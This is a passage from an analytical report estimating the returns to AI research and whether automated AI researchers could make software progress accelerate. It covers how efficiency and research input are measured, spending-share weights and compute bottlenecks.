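In the second model, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose T is fixed at 1,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 raises capability from 100,000 to 1 million in both models. Raising A again to 10,000 raises capability to 10 million in the first model but leaves it at 1 million in the second. Researchers can keep discovering better algorithms, but they can't use them until they get more chips.

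Historical data may not distinguish the two models. In the second model, dividing C by T gives the smaller of A and T. If the algorithms are good enough that A already exceeds T, the result equals T and grows as fast as training computation. With training computation growing 4× to 5× a year, an analyst would estimate r at between 1.26 and 1.46, even though further algorithmic research was adding nothing to capability.

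The real effect is probably less extreme. A company that already had the chips of 2023 and switched from LSTMs to Transformers would get the full 352× gain at once. If chips were fixed at today's level, a new method would still deliver its full gain at today's scale, so progress wouldn't fall back to its small-scale rate. It would lose only the further growth in gains that comes from larger training runs.

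Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of that difference for 2017 to 2023. With computation growing, the total advantage over LSTMs rose from about 77× to 3,360×, or 1.9× a year. At the fixed scale of 2023, the changes made after the Transformer gave a gain of 3.7 × 2.6, or 9.6×, which is 1.5× a year. With research input tripling annually, r falls from 0.57 to 0.34. The comparison leaves out data and post-training, and another invention as important as the Transformer would greatly raise the fixed-scale estimate. But it supports Chan and colleagues' warning that estimates from a period of rapidly growing computation are likely to be too high for one in which computation stays fixed.

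Methods whose benefits depend on scale are also harder to find without large experiments. The Transformer's advantage in a small test was a fraction of its advantage at larger scale, and some methods might even perform worse than existing ones in small training runs. An automated workforce that could run only small tests might therefore reject its best ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* responds to the pessimistic reading by suggesting that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of computation. If chips became the limit, people or AI systems could look for those methods instead, as many university researchers with small budgets already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

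The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much progress such a change of direction would bring. The NanoGPT speedrun made rapid gains on fixed hardware, mostly by using up a stock of existing ideas. But it had few contestants compared with the staff of a large AI company, so its results are weak evidence of what millions of automated researchers could find.

### Data as hidden progress

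Better training data also reduces the computation needed for a given capability, and the residual method counts this reduction as algorithmic progress. In the 2025 essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argued that data accounts for most of that progress. His claim covers better filtering of pre-training text and the post-training material that companies buy or produce.

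There is some evidence that better data contributed much of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 comparison of datasets, whose creators claim that their own filtered dataset made training 10 times as efficient. Gundlach's own rough estimate is a tenfold gain from data since GPT-2, compared with a 27-fold to 41-fold gain from other methods. On a logarithmic scale, data would then account for about 40% of the progress.

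Data's share of the progress looks smaller over longer periods. In the same comparison of datasets, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. On a log scale, a factor of 3 is 11% of the total gain of 22,000× since 2012, and even a factor of 10 is only 23%. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers used the same data for both, so better text can't explain the measured advantage. However, these figures are for pre-training, and Millidge's claim could still be right about recent models if post-training data has become much more important.

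Improvements in training data are hard to measure because a model's loss depends on the text it is tested on. A model trained on encyclopedias will predict encyclopedias well, but that doesn't make it better at writing code. Small experiments may also mislead, because the largest training runs need so much text that developers may have to include material a small run could leave out.

Data can create the same mismatch between output and input as systems engineering does, because a company may pay thousands of outside experts to write examples without counting them among its researchers. Suppose efficiency triples each year and data supplies 40% of that growth. If research input also triples but excludes the people who produce the data, the measured r is 1.00, of which the company's own researchers account for only 0.60. Almost no estimates of AI companies' spending on data have been published,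 so nobody can reliably correct for this.

Automation could also change the supply of data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, while AI systems could keep helping to design new exercises for post-training. Past gains from filtering would then not recur after automation, but gains from new exercises could continue and even speed up, at least in fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answers.

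### Whether the rate is constant

All the conversions to r above assume that efficiency has grown at a constant rate, but the capability scores suggest that it hasn't. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models, they found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, nearly twice as fast.

The residual exaggerates this change. If training computation grew 4.5× a year throughout and k was always 0.168, efficiency improved by about 1.8× a year before the break and about 13× a year after it, so the 6× average doesn't describe either period. The corresponding values of r are 0.54 and 2.36.

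The break may not be real, since the method also found an acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The measured change also fell just short of Ho and colleagues' threshold of a twofold increase. But METR's time horizons also seem to have started growing faster in 2024, and the first reasoning models appeared later that year. If these models brought a one-time gain, simple division will overestimate r. If progress is speeding up for lasting reasons, the long-run average may be too low.

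Ho and colleagues also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, so that b changes but k does not. They note that the true rate of improvement might be higher at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would suggest, but they had too little data to test this. If newer methods have raised k, some of the growth that Ho and colleagues attribute to b depends on larger training runs and would not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

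## How research effort is measured

The values of r for learning methods assume that research input triples each year, but nobody has measured its growth directly. Researchers instead count something, such as papers or employees, and assume that research effort grew at the same rate. If the count grows faster than research effort, the estimate of r is too low. Each of the common proxies can grow faster or slower than research effort.

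| Proxy | What can make r too low | What can make r too high |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | A young field's count starts near zero | Companies publish less of what they do |
| Unique authors | Researchers from older fields switch to the new one | Each author does more work, or has more computing power |
| Laboratory headcount | Sales and product staff grow faster than research staff | Computing power and AI labour grow faster than staff |
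| Spending | Pay rises | Chips get cheaper |
| Experimental compute | Staff numbers grow more slowly than computing power | Faster kernels let each chip run more experiments |
| Tests run | Developers test more trivial changes | Each test needs more computing power |

The last row applies to Stockfish. As improvements to a chess engine get smaller, each one takes more games to confirm (about four times as many if the gain halves). The computing power used for each test can therefore rise while the number of tests stays the same.

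### Papers and authors

Ho and Whitfill describe the research input in their publication-based estimates as the number of papers. They argue that this accounts for differences in productivity, because more productive researchers publish more. Chan and colleagues describe the same input as the number of unique authors, which would count a researcher with ten papers once.

The published descriptions don't make clear whether Ho and Whitfill counted papers or unique authors. Their argument about productive researchers makes sense only if they counted papers. But they also say they followed the approach of earlier work, and Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors. Both ends of the intervals for vision and reinforcement learning are 11% to 26% lower in the newer estimates. A switch to a faster-growing count could explain the drop, but so could data from different years. Ho and Whitfill's public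 code should show which count they used.

Counting papers instead of authors changes the estimate of r only if the number of papers per author changes. If the natural logarithm of the number of authors rises by 0.60 a year and each author publishes 5% more every year, counting papers gives an r about 8% lower.

A larger problem is that both counts miss unpublished research, and leading companies keep much of their work private. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes, for example, that the scaling laws for reinforcement learning in language models remain largely unpublished. If companies do a growing share of the research and publish less of it, both counts grow more slowly than actual research effort, and the estimate of r is too high. Neither count includes computing power or the engineers who train models without writing papers.

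### Narrow counts, broad counts and spillovers

The measure also depends on which papers are counted as part of a field. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people who had published papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was a small specialty in 2012, when their series begins, which helps explain the nearly 600-fold rise in the count. Many of the new authors had probably worked on vision before and switched to deep learning. For reinforcement learning, the search used only the reinforcement learning label.

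Suppose ten people in a field of 1,000 use a new method, and ten years later 1,000 people in a field of 1,990 do. The narrow count, which includes only the method's users, has grown by 0.46 log units a year, and the broad count, which includes the whole field, by 0.07. If efficiency also grew by 0.46 log units a year, r is 1.0 on the narrow count and 6.7 on the broad one. The narrow count rises when a researcher already in the field switches methods, even though the field has gained nobody. The broad count includes, at full weight, people whose work may have contributed nothing to the new method. The two growth rates converge only once most of the field has switched.

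In principle, researchers could use the efficiency data to choose between counts of research effort, since the right count should help predict progress. Erdil and colleagues are pessimistic, because often none of the available counts predicts progress significantly better than a model with no research input.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues had the same difficulty in their study of research productivity. They wanted to include the price of light, which has a long historical record, but the price fell because of inventions including electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They could not construct a data series for research effort that covered all of that work, so they left light out.

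Language models have also benefited from research in other fields. The Transformer uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, making networks with many layers easier to train. Ho and Whitfill point out that this idea drew heavily on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the work that produced it, but adding all vision papers would include much research that never helped language models.

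Counting only the research done inside AI companies leaves out academic research, whose ideas OpenAI's researchers use. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. But Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the big companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models. They also could not make the correction, because they had no record of how much computing power academic researchers had used over time.

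### A calculation from one company

Ho and Whitfill's other estimate avoids publications by using OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. It combines the two growth rates into one:

g_I = ε_K · g_K + (1 − ε_K) · g_L

Here g_K is the growth rate of compute and g_L that of staff. The weight ε_K is an elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. Ho and Whitfill put g_K at 1.3, g_L at 0.85 and ε_K at 0.67, so

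g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

They use estimates of the computation needed for training to put efficiency growth at 1.1 a year in natural-log terms, or roughly a tripling. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, which is just under the threshold and below their three central estimates from publications.

The weight of 0.67 on compute comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, included pay in stock and used a broader definition of research spending, compute's share rose to about 75%. They use the average of the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an older estimate consistent with this, in which researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

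### Why spending shares can serve as weights

The formula requires how much each input contributes to research, but a budget shows what the company pays for each input. Spending is proportional to contribution if the company gets as much research as it can for its money. If the last dollar spent on compute produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, the company would move money into compute until the two were equally productive. With the 2024 figures, 1% more compute costs $10 million and 1% more staff costs $7 million. When the last dollar spent on each is equally productive, 1% more compute adds 10/7 as much research as 1% more staff, so the elasticities of compute and staff are in the ratio of 10 to 7.

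The elasticities can be calculated from their ratio by assuming that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. They then sum to 1 and equal the spending shares, 0.59 and 0.41. This assumption is harmless because if doubling effort less than doubles progress, the exponent λ in the Jones law accounts for it.

The argument fails if the company can't buy as much as it wants at the going price. During a chip shortage, the last chip is worth more to the company than it costs, so compute's share of spending understates its elasticity. If recruiting more researchers means raising everyone's pay, 1% more staff costs more than 1% of the wage bill, and staff's share of spending understates its elasticity instead. A high price alone doesn't cause an error, even if it results from Nvidia's dominance of the chip market, because the company still weighs compute against staff at the prices it pays.

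Companies can also misjudge what helps their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that when this happens, spending shares are evidence of what the company believes each input is worth. A company may also buy chips ahead of need, or pay researchers partly to keep them from joining a competitor. A budget from one year also gives little information about how the shares changed between 2022 and 2025.

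Doubts about how to weight staff and compute have little effect on the estimate from OpenAI. A compute share of 0.59 gives an r of 0.99, and a share of 0.75 gives 0.93. The weights would matter more if staff and compute had grown at very different rates.

### Changing the inputs

The table keeps efficiency growth at 1.1 and changes only the measure of research input. Everything except the inputs to the first row was calculated for this report.

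| Research input | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and compute, as Ho and Whitfill measure them | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Compute only | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Both, with the researchers' share of staff falling from 75% to 50% in three years | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Both, with a correction for cheaper chips | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Both, plus outside research with a third of the weight and growth of 0.30 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
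| Staff and near-frontier experiments | 0.28 | 3.9 |

Measuring research effort by staff alone makes r too high because it leaves out compute, the faster-growing input. A company with the same researchers and three times as many chips can test more ideas, but a staff-only estimate attributes the resulting progress to staff. Using compute alone makes r too low because it overstates how fast total research effort has grown.

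The fourth row allows for the difference between staff and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected headcounts for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. Their source did not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so they had to assume that the proportion of researchers and engineers stayed constant. A company that starts selling a popular product could easily hire salespeople faster than researchers, and total headcount would then overstate the growth of research. This hardly matters in the table, because staff have only a third of the weight.

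The correction for cheaper chips is larger. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.3 comes from OpenAI's yearly spending on compute, and a dollar buys more computation each year. If chips became five times as cost-effective between 2019 and 2024, as in the corrected GPT-2 comparison, and kept improving at that rate, the quantity of compute grew by about 0.32 a year more than spending did, and r should be lower. But if serving customers took a growing share of OpenAI's computing power, research compute grew more slowly than the total, and r should be higher.

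Spending on staff is just as hard to interpret, because wages change. A company that doubles its researchers' pay doubles its wage bill without adding any researchers. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument that dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, may not fully correct for this, because the next researcher a company hires may be less productive than its average one. Adjusting the whole research budget would require a price index that combines wages with falling chip prices, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that no ready-made index suits AI research.

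The sixth row shows how spillovers could affect r. Its weight and growth rate are only illustrative, but they raise r from just below the threshold to well above it.

The largest change comes from the last row, which replaces compute with the number of large experiments it can support. Whitfill and Wu reason that as a company's biggest models grow, its experiments have to grow with them. They measure the number of experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that allows for lessons from smaller experiments. If research compute and training compute grow at the same rate, this number stays constant, and research input grows only through staff. With the same weights as before, research input grows at 0.33 × 0.85, or 0.28 a year, and r is 3.9.

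Counting near-frontier experiments may describe research better than counting chips, but the data are too poor to test this. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three.

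The estimates may disagree partly because they define experiments differently. The second counts all training that did not directly shape a released model as an experiment, and the first may not. If the ratio was constant over time, its size wouldn't affect the growth of research compute. But two estimates for the same company in the same year differ by a factor of 27, so there is little evidence that anyone knows how the ratio changed.

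### Throughput as an input

Better kernels speed up both training runs and experiments. If an engineer makes the code 30% faster, researchers can run 30% more experiments on the same chips. Growth in experimental compute should therefore include the throughput gain, whether or not the efficiency series includes it.

Whether a measure of compute captures this depends on its unit, as it does for efficiency. Counting the operations that experiments actually perform includes throughput gains, but counting chips, chip-hours or dollars leaves them out. Ho and Whitfill's growth rate comes from dollars. If throughput grew by 1.3× a year, or 0.26, the growth of compute rises from 1.3 to 1.56 and

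g_I = 0.67 × 1.56 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.33

With efficiency growth still at 1.1, r falls from 0.96 to about 0.83. This is again the report's own calculation, as is the table below, which shows the effect of also counting throughput in the efficiency series.

| | Input leaves throughput out | Input includes throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency leaves throughput out | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Efficiency includes throughput | 1.18 | 1.03 |

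Adding speedups to the efficiency series while still measuring compute in dollars would raise r from 0.96 to 1.18. Counting them in both the efficiency series and the compute measure raises it only to 1.03. About two-thirds of the increase disappears because part of the measured progress came from researchers being able to run more experiments.

In general, throughput growth adds its full amount to the numerator of r but only ε_K times that amount to the denominator. Counting it in both therefore raises r if r was below 1/ε_K (about 1.5 here) and lowers it if r was above that.

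The correction may be smaller in practice. Published figures for large training runs show no rise in utilisation after 2022, so most of the growth since then would have to come from lower-precision numbers. Small experiments may also gain less than large training runs, for example if researchers spend much of their time waiting for an experiment to start or writing code they will use only once. If experiments gained nothing from throughput work, the left-hand column would be correct.

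### AI labour

All these measures leave out some or all of the research that AI systems now do. This hardly matters for most of the historical data. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, and they call only 2024 borderline. The same assumption isn't safe for estimates that use more recent progress. If AI systems help produce the efficiency gains but aren't counted as research input, the estimate of r will be too high.

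*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. Coding inference means running AI systems to write code for the company's own research. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and these have very different implications for r.

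A headcount doesn't include the work AI does. One correction is to multiply the number of employees by how much more each one gets done with AI. If AI doubled each employee's output over two years, that would add 0.35 a year to staff growth of 0.85. The staff-only estimate of r would then fall from 1.29 to 0.92, and the estimate with both inputs would fall from 0.96 to 0.87.

Evidence for the size of such a correction is weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4× to 2×, and another in which Anthropic's staff reported about 4×. It describes the second figure as very likely too high. It also cites Anthropic's report that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But code is only one part of research, and AI systems may write more lines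 than people would for the same task.

A measure that uses total research compute already includes the chips that run the AI systems. If a company moves 10% of its research chips from experiments to AI coders, its total research compute doesn't change. A spending-weighted measure would barely change either, because chips are about equally valuable in both uses if the company allocates them well. The 100-fold increase therefore doesn't mean that research input grew anything like 100-fold, since much of the increase may have come from moving chips between uses.

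The total leaves out the increase in work that AI systems do per chip-hour as they become more capable or need less computing power to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* represents effective AI labour as C^γ · K, where K is the computing power that runs the systems, C is their capability and γ is the value of better systems relative to more of them. A count of chips measures growth in K but not in C.

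Suppose the work per chip-hour triples each year. If AI labour uses 1% of research compute, this adds only 0.67 × 0.01 × 1.10, or 0.007, to the growth of research input, and r stays at about 0.95. If it uses 10%, r falls to 0.90, and if it uses 50%, r falls to 0.72. OpenAI did not give the actual share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves AI labour out of its estimate of r, on the grounds that AI labour's share of spending is probably still small and that the paper's efficiency rate dates from 2024.

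### What companies could disclose

Companies could replace most of these proxies with figures from their own accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the figures they could publish and the proxies outsiders use in the meantime.

| What companies could publish | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Total headcounts |
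| Spending on experimental compute, by research area and year | Estimates of its share of research compute at a few organisations |
| Spending on compute for AI labour, by research area and year | No figures for its share of spending |
| Total research spending each year, with an index of input prices | Estimates of compute spending from some companies' public filings, without a series over time |
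| Training computation of models since 2024 | Uncertain estimates |
| Spending on data | Almost nothing |

The paper also calls for direct measures of how much AI systems contribute to research. Anthropic's 26% figure for automated research work, published in September 2026, is a partial measure of this. But it is a share of work rather than spending, so it can't serve as a weight in the formula for research input. OpenAI's 100-fold figure measures how much a share grew, but not how large it is. Neither figure shows how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI labour.

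Chan and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, describe companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. They say current mandatory rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify which figures to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports, including the breakdown of research spending needed to estimate r.

Some of the missing information is about situations companies have never tried, such as giving a team twice the researchers and the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, though using AI labour in place of human labour could reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and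 with both.

Suppose managers estimate that progress would be 1.3 times as fast with twice the researchers and 1.5 times as fast with twice the compute. The elasticities are then log₂ 1.3, or 0.38, and log₂ 1.5, or 0.58, so compute has about 61% of the total weight, close to its share of OpenAI's 2024 budget. If the two inputs contribute independently, doubling both should make progress 1.3 × 1.5, or 1.95, times as fast. A much higher estimate for doubling both would mean that extra researchers help little without extra compute, and fixed weights would then poorly predict what happens when only one input grows.

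## Which gains feed back into research

The threshold of 1 assumes that research input rises in proportion to efficiency. Whether this holds depends on which kind of efficiency has risen and how the company uses the gain. Faster serving lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and a better training method produces more capable ones. Either may also free chips for experiments. These uses determine the weights in the condition w_S · r_S + w_H · r_H > 1.

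### More copies of the same system

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the tokens a model needs for a day of research work. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. This gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the tokens needed per day of work could be ten times higher or lower.

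Inference throughput directly affects the size of the workforce. A kernel that generates 10% more tokens per chip-hour adds 10% to the workforce, and a model that reaches the same answers with half as many tokens doubles it. This is the first of Chan and colleagues' two cases, and it doesn't require judging how much a more intelligent researcher is worth.

A company can also use faster inference to make each copy think faster. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that doubling the number of AI researchers makes software progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. Doubling their thinking speed instead would make it 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as fast, because faster researchers don't get in each other's way as extra ones do. On these assumptions, speculative decoding could help research even if it slightly reduced the number of copies.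 But the exponents are largely guesses, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the penalty on parallel work.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, although inference efficiency corresponds most directly to the size of the workforce. Nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

Davidson and Houlden relate training efficiency to inference efficiency through the Chinchilla rule, under which model size and the amount of training text grow in proportion. If a better method lets a model be Z times smaller, running it takes Z times less compute. Training it takes Z² times less, because the smaller model also needs Z times less text. A fourfold gain in training efficiency would then bring only a twofold gain in inference efficiency. Other improvements reduce training and inference compute by the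 same factor, so Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold training gain brings an inference gain of between two and four times.

In image recognition, the efficiency of running and training systems improved at almost the same rate. Forethought reports OpenAI's findings that the compute needed to run leading systems fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months, and the compute needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, Chan and colleagues cite much faster falls in the price of a given capability, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but these include the effect of cheaper hardware. The attempt described earlier to remove that effect from the prices of open models left a fall of only about 3× a year.

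In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate r from runtime efficiency alone. They start from the computer-vision estimate of about 1.4, reduce it to about 1 for the conversion from training to inference, and then raise it to between 1 and 2 for techniques that the vision series leaves out, including distillation, lower-precision numbers, better caching and sending easy tasks to smaller models. Several of these are throughput gains. A series that measures how many AI researchers a company can run should include them, because a count of training operations would leave out part of the growth in that number.

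### More capable systems

In Chan and colleagues' second case, higher training efficiency produces a more capable system rather than more copies. They assume the effect is linear, so if training efficiency doubles, each copy of the new system does as much research as two copies of the old one.

The true value could be higher because, as Chan and colleagues point out, even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. It could also be lower if most research consists of tasks that the old system already did well enough.

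*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that each doubling of training efficiency doubles the workforce twice. Part of this gain comes from the new system being more capable, and half a doubling comes from it needing less compute to run than a model that reached the same capability through extra training compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2.

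*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale using their scores on many tests. Its capability variable C is the exponential of the index, so one extra point multiplies C by e. In its formula for effective AI labour, C^γ · K, the paper puts γ between 0.15 and 0.3. It also estimates that C rises by about 6.5% when training compute rises by 1%, and assumes the same response to training efficiency. The value of training efficiency in effective researchers is therefore

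0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1.0 to 0.3 × 6.5 ≈ 2.0

Raising training efficiency by 1% has the same effect as adding 1% to 2% more AI researchers. Doubling it adds about 4.5 points to the index and has the same effect as making the AI workforce 2 to 3.9 times as large. The range for γ comes from a 2023 study of how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute. A limitation noted in the paper is that it combines estimates from separate studies, which used different tasks and generations of models.

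The table applies these conversions to the same starting estimate, a computer-vision r of 1.4.

| Conversion | Doublings of AI labour per doubling of training efficiency | Converted r |
|---|---|---|
| Inference savings only, Davidson and Houlden | 0.5 to 1 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Linear assumption, Chan and colleagues | 1 | 1.4 |
| ECI calculation | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Capability and running cost, Davidson and Houlden | 1.7 to 2.5 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

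The highest value is five times the lowest, even though every row uses the same efficiency record and number of researchers. In the earlier example, adding throughput growth of 1.3× a year to the series raised r by only 0.24. The conversion is also harder to check, because it requires knowing how much research a more capable system would do.

All four conversions give the effect on AI labour, which is only one part of research input. If AI labour accounts for 10% of research spending, 1% more training efficiency adds 0.1% to 0.2% to total research input by increasing AI labour. Full automation would remove human salaries from research spending, but the company would still have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and their experiments.

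Training gains can also shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, a company splits a 30-fold gain between a run three times shorter and a tenfold increase in effective compute. For progress to keep accelerating, training runs have to keep getting shorter, which uses up some of the gain. In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden require training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. A doubling of the pace that would otherwise have taken five doublings of software then takes six. This makes any acceleration more gradual without moving the threshold, and it hardly changes their results.

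### Forethought's route from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's first report on the subject, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also starts from the vision estimate of 1.4 for r. It suggests that capability improvements could double r, and that post-training and faster inference could double it again. The best guess in the report is between 1 and 4, lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips is fixed. Davidson and Houlden later set out the adjustments one by one.

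| Adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision estimate | – | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency also improves capability | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Algorithms no longer benefit from larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two measurements of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI found 9 months, while OpenAI found 16 months when it held the capability level fixed. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to methods that work only at larger scales. But Epoch's data run to 2022 and OpenAI's stop in 2019, so some of the difference could come from the periods covered.

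For the last step, they assume that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. Three orders of magnitude of improvement by 2030 would lower r from 1.7 to 1.2. They call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty" and estimated it partly by comparing AI training with human learning.

Most of these numbers are judgements, so the median of 1.2 is weak evidence that r is above 1. If Chan and colleagues' linear assumption replaced the factor of 2 and the later proportional adjustments stayed the same, the median would be 0.6. Using the small experiments alone would give 1.0, and using the human productivity studies alone would give 1.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range from a third of their median to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6, and treat equal proportional changes within it as equally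 likely. This gives a probability of about 58% that r is above 1, which they round to 60%.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

The largest disagreement is over the cut for experimental compute. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter, whereas Ho and Whitfill reduce it by a factor of three when chips are fixed. The larger cut follows from the weights in their calculation for OpenAI, where compute has a weight of 0.67 and labour 0.33. Research input is then

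I = L^0.33 · E^0.67

where L is labour and E is compute for experiments. If E cannot grow, doubling the AI workforce raises research input by only 26%, and the condition for acceleration becomes 0.33 · r > 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and their estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to 0.32. None is then close to the threshold.

Forethought replies in its report that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms improved enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. E would then measure experiments rather than chips, and it would grow along with A. If both L and E are proportional to A, so is I, and the original threshold applies again.

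The truth could lie between these cases. Suppose 1% more efficiency allows e% more useful experiments on the same chips. Acceleration then requires

r · (0.33 + 0.67 · e) > 1

If r is 1.39, e has to exceed 0.58 for progress to speed up. If r is 1.9, an e of 0.29 is enough. If r is 0.96, progress slows even when the compute needed per experiment falls in full proportion to efficiency gains.

Better training kernels feed back into research because they usually speed up experiments as well. A more efficient way to serve finished models does so only if it frees inference chips that the company can reassign to research.

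Experiments may matter less than OpenAI's budget suggests. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews from AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, in which AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22. If labour's exponent were the remaining 0.78, fixing the number of chips would lower an r of 1.39 only to 1.08. But the researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't tried, and a team might cope with less compute for a while by relying on what it had learned from earlier large experiments.

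Forethought also suggests that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment. They could catch bugs before a run starts, stop the run once the result is clear, and extrapolate from smaller tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Learning more from each experiment would raise e, but extrapolation may fail for methods whose benefits depend on scale, which have produced much of the measured progress.

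### Whether labour can replace compute

The formula with fixed exponents assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, equals 1. This is the same measure used earlier for research tasks, and it describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, abundant AI labour can increasingly make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping.

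The table shows how much research input rises when the AI workforce grows and compute for experiments stays fixed. In every row, labour starts with a third of the weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 1 | 2.1× | 4.6× | 9.8× |
| 2 | 2.9× | 16× | 123× |

The threefold cut in r is therefore right only if σ is 1. If σ is 2, labour's share of the weight rises towards 100% as the workforce grows, so the cut disappears. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited workforce could not raise research input by more than 50%, and no finite r would sustain acceleration.

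Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the headcounts and compute of four AI companies. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more compute per researcher, and a larger shift means one can more easily replace the other. Their first specification, which treats research compute itself as the input, suggests that labour and compute are substitutes, so a larger AI workforce could make up for a fixed number of chips.

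The second specification counts experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, and under it labour and compute are complements. The same data can support the opposite answer because this specification changes both the quantity and the price. Although chip-hours have become cheaper, near-frontier experiments have become more expensive as the largest models have grown. If companies kept running these experiments despite the rising price, that suggests labour could not easily replace them.

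The second specification also weakens the argument that better software makes experiments cheaper. Suppose a company has 300 units of research compute and uses another 100 to train its largest model. If a useful experiment takes 10 units, the company can run 30. Better algorithms then double the efficiency of all training. If the old experiments are still informative, each takes 5 units and the company can run 60. But if the company uses the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute, and experiments have to grow in proportion, each still takes 10 units and the company can still run only 30. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains don't resolve this bottleneck by themselves, because they make research and training proportionally more efficient.

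The company could keep its largest model at the old level and run 60 experiments, but it would give up the more capable researchers that a larger effective run would produce. Under this specification, the same training gain can't provide both benefits in full.

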